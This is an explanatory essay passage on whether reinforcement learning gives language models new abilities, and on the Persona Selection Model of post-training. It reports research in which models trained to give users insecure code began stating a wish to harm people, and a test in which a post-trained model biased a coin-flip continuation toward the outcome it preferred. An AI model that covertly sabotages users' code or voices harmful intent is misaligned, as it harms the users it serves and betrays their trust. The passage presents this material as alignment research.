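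In *What Broke & Why* (2026), reinforcement learning raised the accuracy of Qwen3 14B on a single attempt by 2.1 percentage points but lowered the share of problems it solved within 64 attempts (pass@64) from 66.7% to 63.3%. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) looked at 29 school mathematics problems that a small model answered correctly only after training. The base model solved 23.5% of them on a single sampled attempt and all 29 within 64 attempts. These problems were easy for a test that allows so many attempts, so the result is weak evidence about hard ones. In the same study, short training mainly taught the model to format its answers as the grader expected. A further 2,000 steps raised accuracy under lenient grading from 30.0% to 40.8%, which formatting does not explain.

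#### What reweighting would do

Some versions of this training add a penalty of $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the base model. For a given prompt, the best possible result under that penalty is

$$\pi(y) \propto q(y) \, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

where $q$ is the base model's distribution over responses and the reward $r$ is 1 for a correct response and 0 for a wrong one. This is the same kind of calculation as Bayes' rule, with the reward in place of evidence. It can't make an impossible response possible, and it keeps the relative probabilities of the correct responses as they were.

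With $\beta = 0.2$, the odds of a correct response rise by a factor of about 148. In the example, the chance of a correct response would rise from 10% to 94% on problem A and from 2% to 75% on problem B. The chance of solving a problem would rise for any number of attempts, so ideal reweighting never produces the crossover that Yue and colleagues observed. The decline after many attempts must come from how training works in practice. For example, a network uses the same weights for every problem, so strengthening a method that suits some problems can weaken a method that others need.

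Reweighting can also look like a new ability. Suppose a solution requires 20 decisions, and the base model makes each one correctly half the time. Its chance of getting all of them right is about one in a million, so it would almost never find the solution in 64 attempts. If training raises the probability of each correct decision to 95%, the model solves the problem in 36% of attempts. Whether this counts as a new ability is partly a matter of definition, since a base model gives nearly every text some probability above zero.

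#### Evidence for new abilities

The clearest evidence on the other side comes from agents, models that use tools such as search engines over many steps. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) reports that the trained agent's lead over its base model grew with more attempts instead of shrinking. The paper attributes the gain to reweighting, in which training favoured the existing strategies that more often led to correct answers, mostly by changing how the agent combined the information it had found. This resembles the example with 20 decisions, in which modest changes to each step make a very unlikely sequence likely.

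*KARL* (2026) describes a search agent that did better with two attempts after reinforcement learning than its base model did with 16, and takes this as evidence that training went beyond solutions the base model could already produce. But 16 attempts is a small number, since some base models in Yue's experiments needed 100 or more to match their trained versions.

Other methods supply solutions from outside the model. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) identified problems that a base model could rarely or never solve, provided guidance from a teacher on those problems, and then continued with reinforcement learning. This raised both pass@1 and pass@256 for models from the Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek families. It does not show that reinforcement learning can find new solutions by itself, because the teacher may have supplied them.

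*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, suggests that the effect of further training depends on how close a task is to the limit of the base model's ability. If the base model already succeeds sometimes, training mainly makes success more reliable, while near the limit it may produce new behaviour. This fits most of the results. For the data generation view, it means the base model's distribution is a good guide to behaviour after short training on familiar problems, but a poorer guide after long training on tasks with many steps.

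### A character learned from the corpus

Post-training also gives a model a consistent manner, such as a polite and knowledgeable assistant's. Marks, Lindsey and Olah, three researchers at Anthropic, propose in *The Persona Selection Model* (2026) that this manner belongs to a character the model could already imitate. In their account, a network learns during pre-training to predict what many kinds of people, fictional characters and machines would write. Post-training then selects and refines one of these characters, the Assistant. The researchers credit earlier writers with the idea.

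In the data generation view, the character is a latent concept, and post-training supplies evidence about it. The strictest version of this view treats fine-tuning as Bayesian conditioning, so each training example raises the probability of the characters who would have written it and lowers the probability of the others.

This accounts for a result by Betley and colleagues. They trained models to give users insecure code in response to simple programming requests, and the models began saying in unrelated conversations that they wanted to harm people. Suppose the model starts with a probability of 99% that the Assistant is well-meaning and 1% that it is malicious. Suppose also that a well-meaning programmer writes insecure code 2% of the time and a malicious one 60% of the time. Each insecure example multiplies the odds of malice by 30, so the probability rises from 1% to 23% after one example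 and 90% after two. If the user had asked for insecure code, perhaps to teach a class, both characters would be about equally likely to supply it, and the example would provide almost no evidence of malice. As this predicts, models trained on the same code with such requests did not become broadly harmful.

The calculation is only an analogy, because fine-tuning changes weights and does not compute these odds explicitly. But other experiments that Marks and colleagues review support the idea:

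- Researchers trained a model on statements that an assistant called Pangolin answers in German, without any examples of it doing so. The model then answered in German when told to respond as Pangolin.
- In GPT-4o, one internal feature had a strong effect on the harmful behaviour that followed narrow training. The same feature was active when the model read quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text.
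- Lu and colleagues found a direction in models' internal activity that separates the Assistant from other characters. It already existed in the base models, where it seems to represent helpful, professional people.

Outside conversations, post-trained models often still behave like base models. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 a request for a poem about cats without the usual conversation formatting. The model continued the text as if it came from a data file for a programming notebook, instead of writing a poem.

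#### Findings that selection does not explain

Some results are hard to reconcile with the idea that post-training only selects a character. In one experiment, the researchers wrote a user's message that assigned Claude Sonnet 4.5 one of two tasks by a coin flip. Heads meant a probability problem, and tails meant a program for poisoning a city's water. The message stopped just before the result. When the model continued the message, it gave heads an 88% probability and tails 1%. The base model usually gave the two results about equal probability in such tests.

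The user wrote the message, and the Assistant's preferences should not affect how a coin lands, so we would not expect a model that still predicted ordinary text to favour heads. Marks and colleagues suggest that the Assistant's traits may have spread to everything the model writes, or that the model now predicts stories that turn out as the Assistant would like. Either explanation means that post-training changed predictions outside the Assistant's own replies.

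Post-training can also create internal features that the base model does not have. One study found that these made up less than 1% of all features, and many relate to refusals or to questions about the model's emotions. Small models trained on difficult chess puzzles appear to have learned a new skill rather than revealing one they already had. Marks and colleagues also cite opposing evidence that models had difficulty learning encryption schemes that are rare in pre-training data.

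Some errors do not resemble those any likely character would make. Asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 confirmed it in its written reasoning, then answered "No" and corrected itself. Marks and colleagues interpret this as a failed attempt to combine two traits of the Assistant, a habit of answering "No" to simple arithmetic questions and a commitment to being right. That may be correct, but it makes the proposal harder to test, because few observations could refute it if human-like behaviour counts as support and other behaviour counts as poor imitation. The coin experiment is more informative because it compares the post-trained model with its base model.

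The amount of post-training may matter too. Networks that start from random weights can learn chess and Go by reinforcement learning alone, with no human character to imitate, so enough post-training could in principle produce behaviour that depends little on the pre-training corpus. Marks and colleagues expect models to become less like their base models as post-training grows. They add that post-training expanded substantially during 2025, but their account did not become noticeably worse at predicting how models behave.
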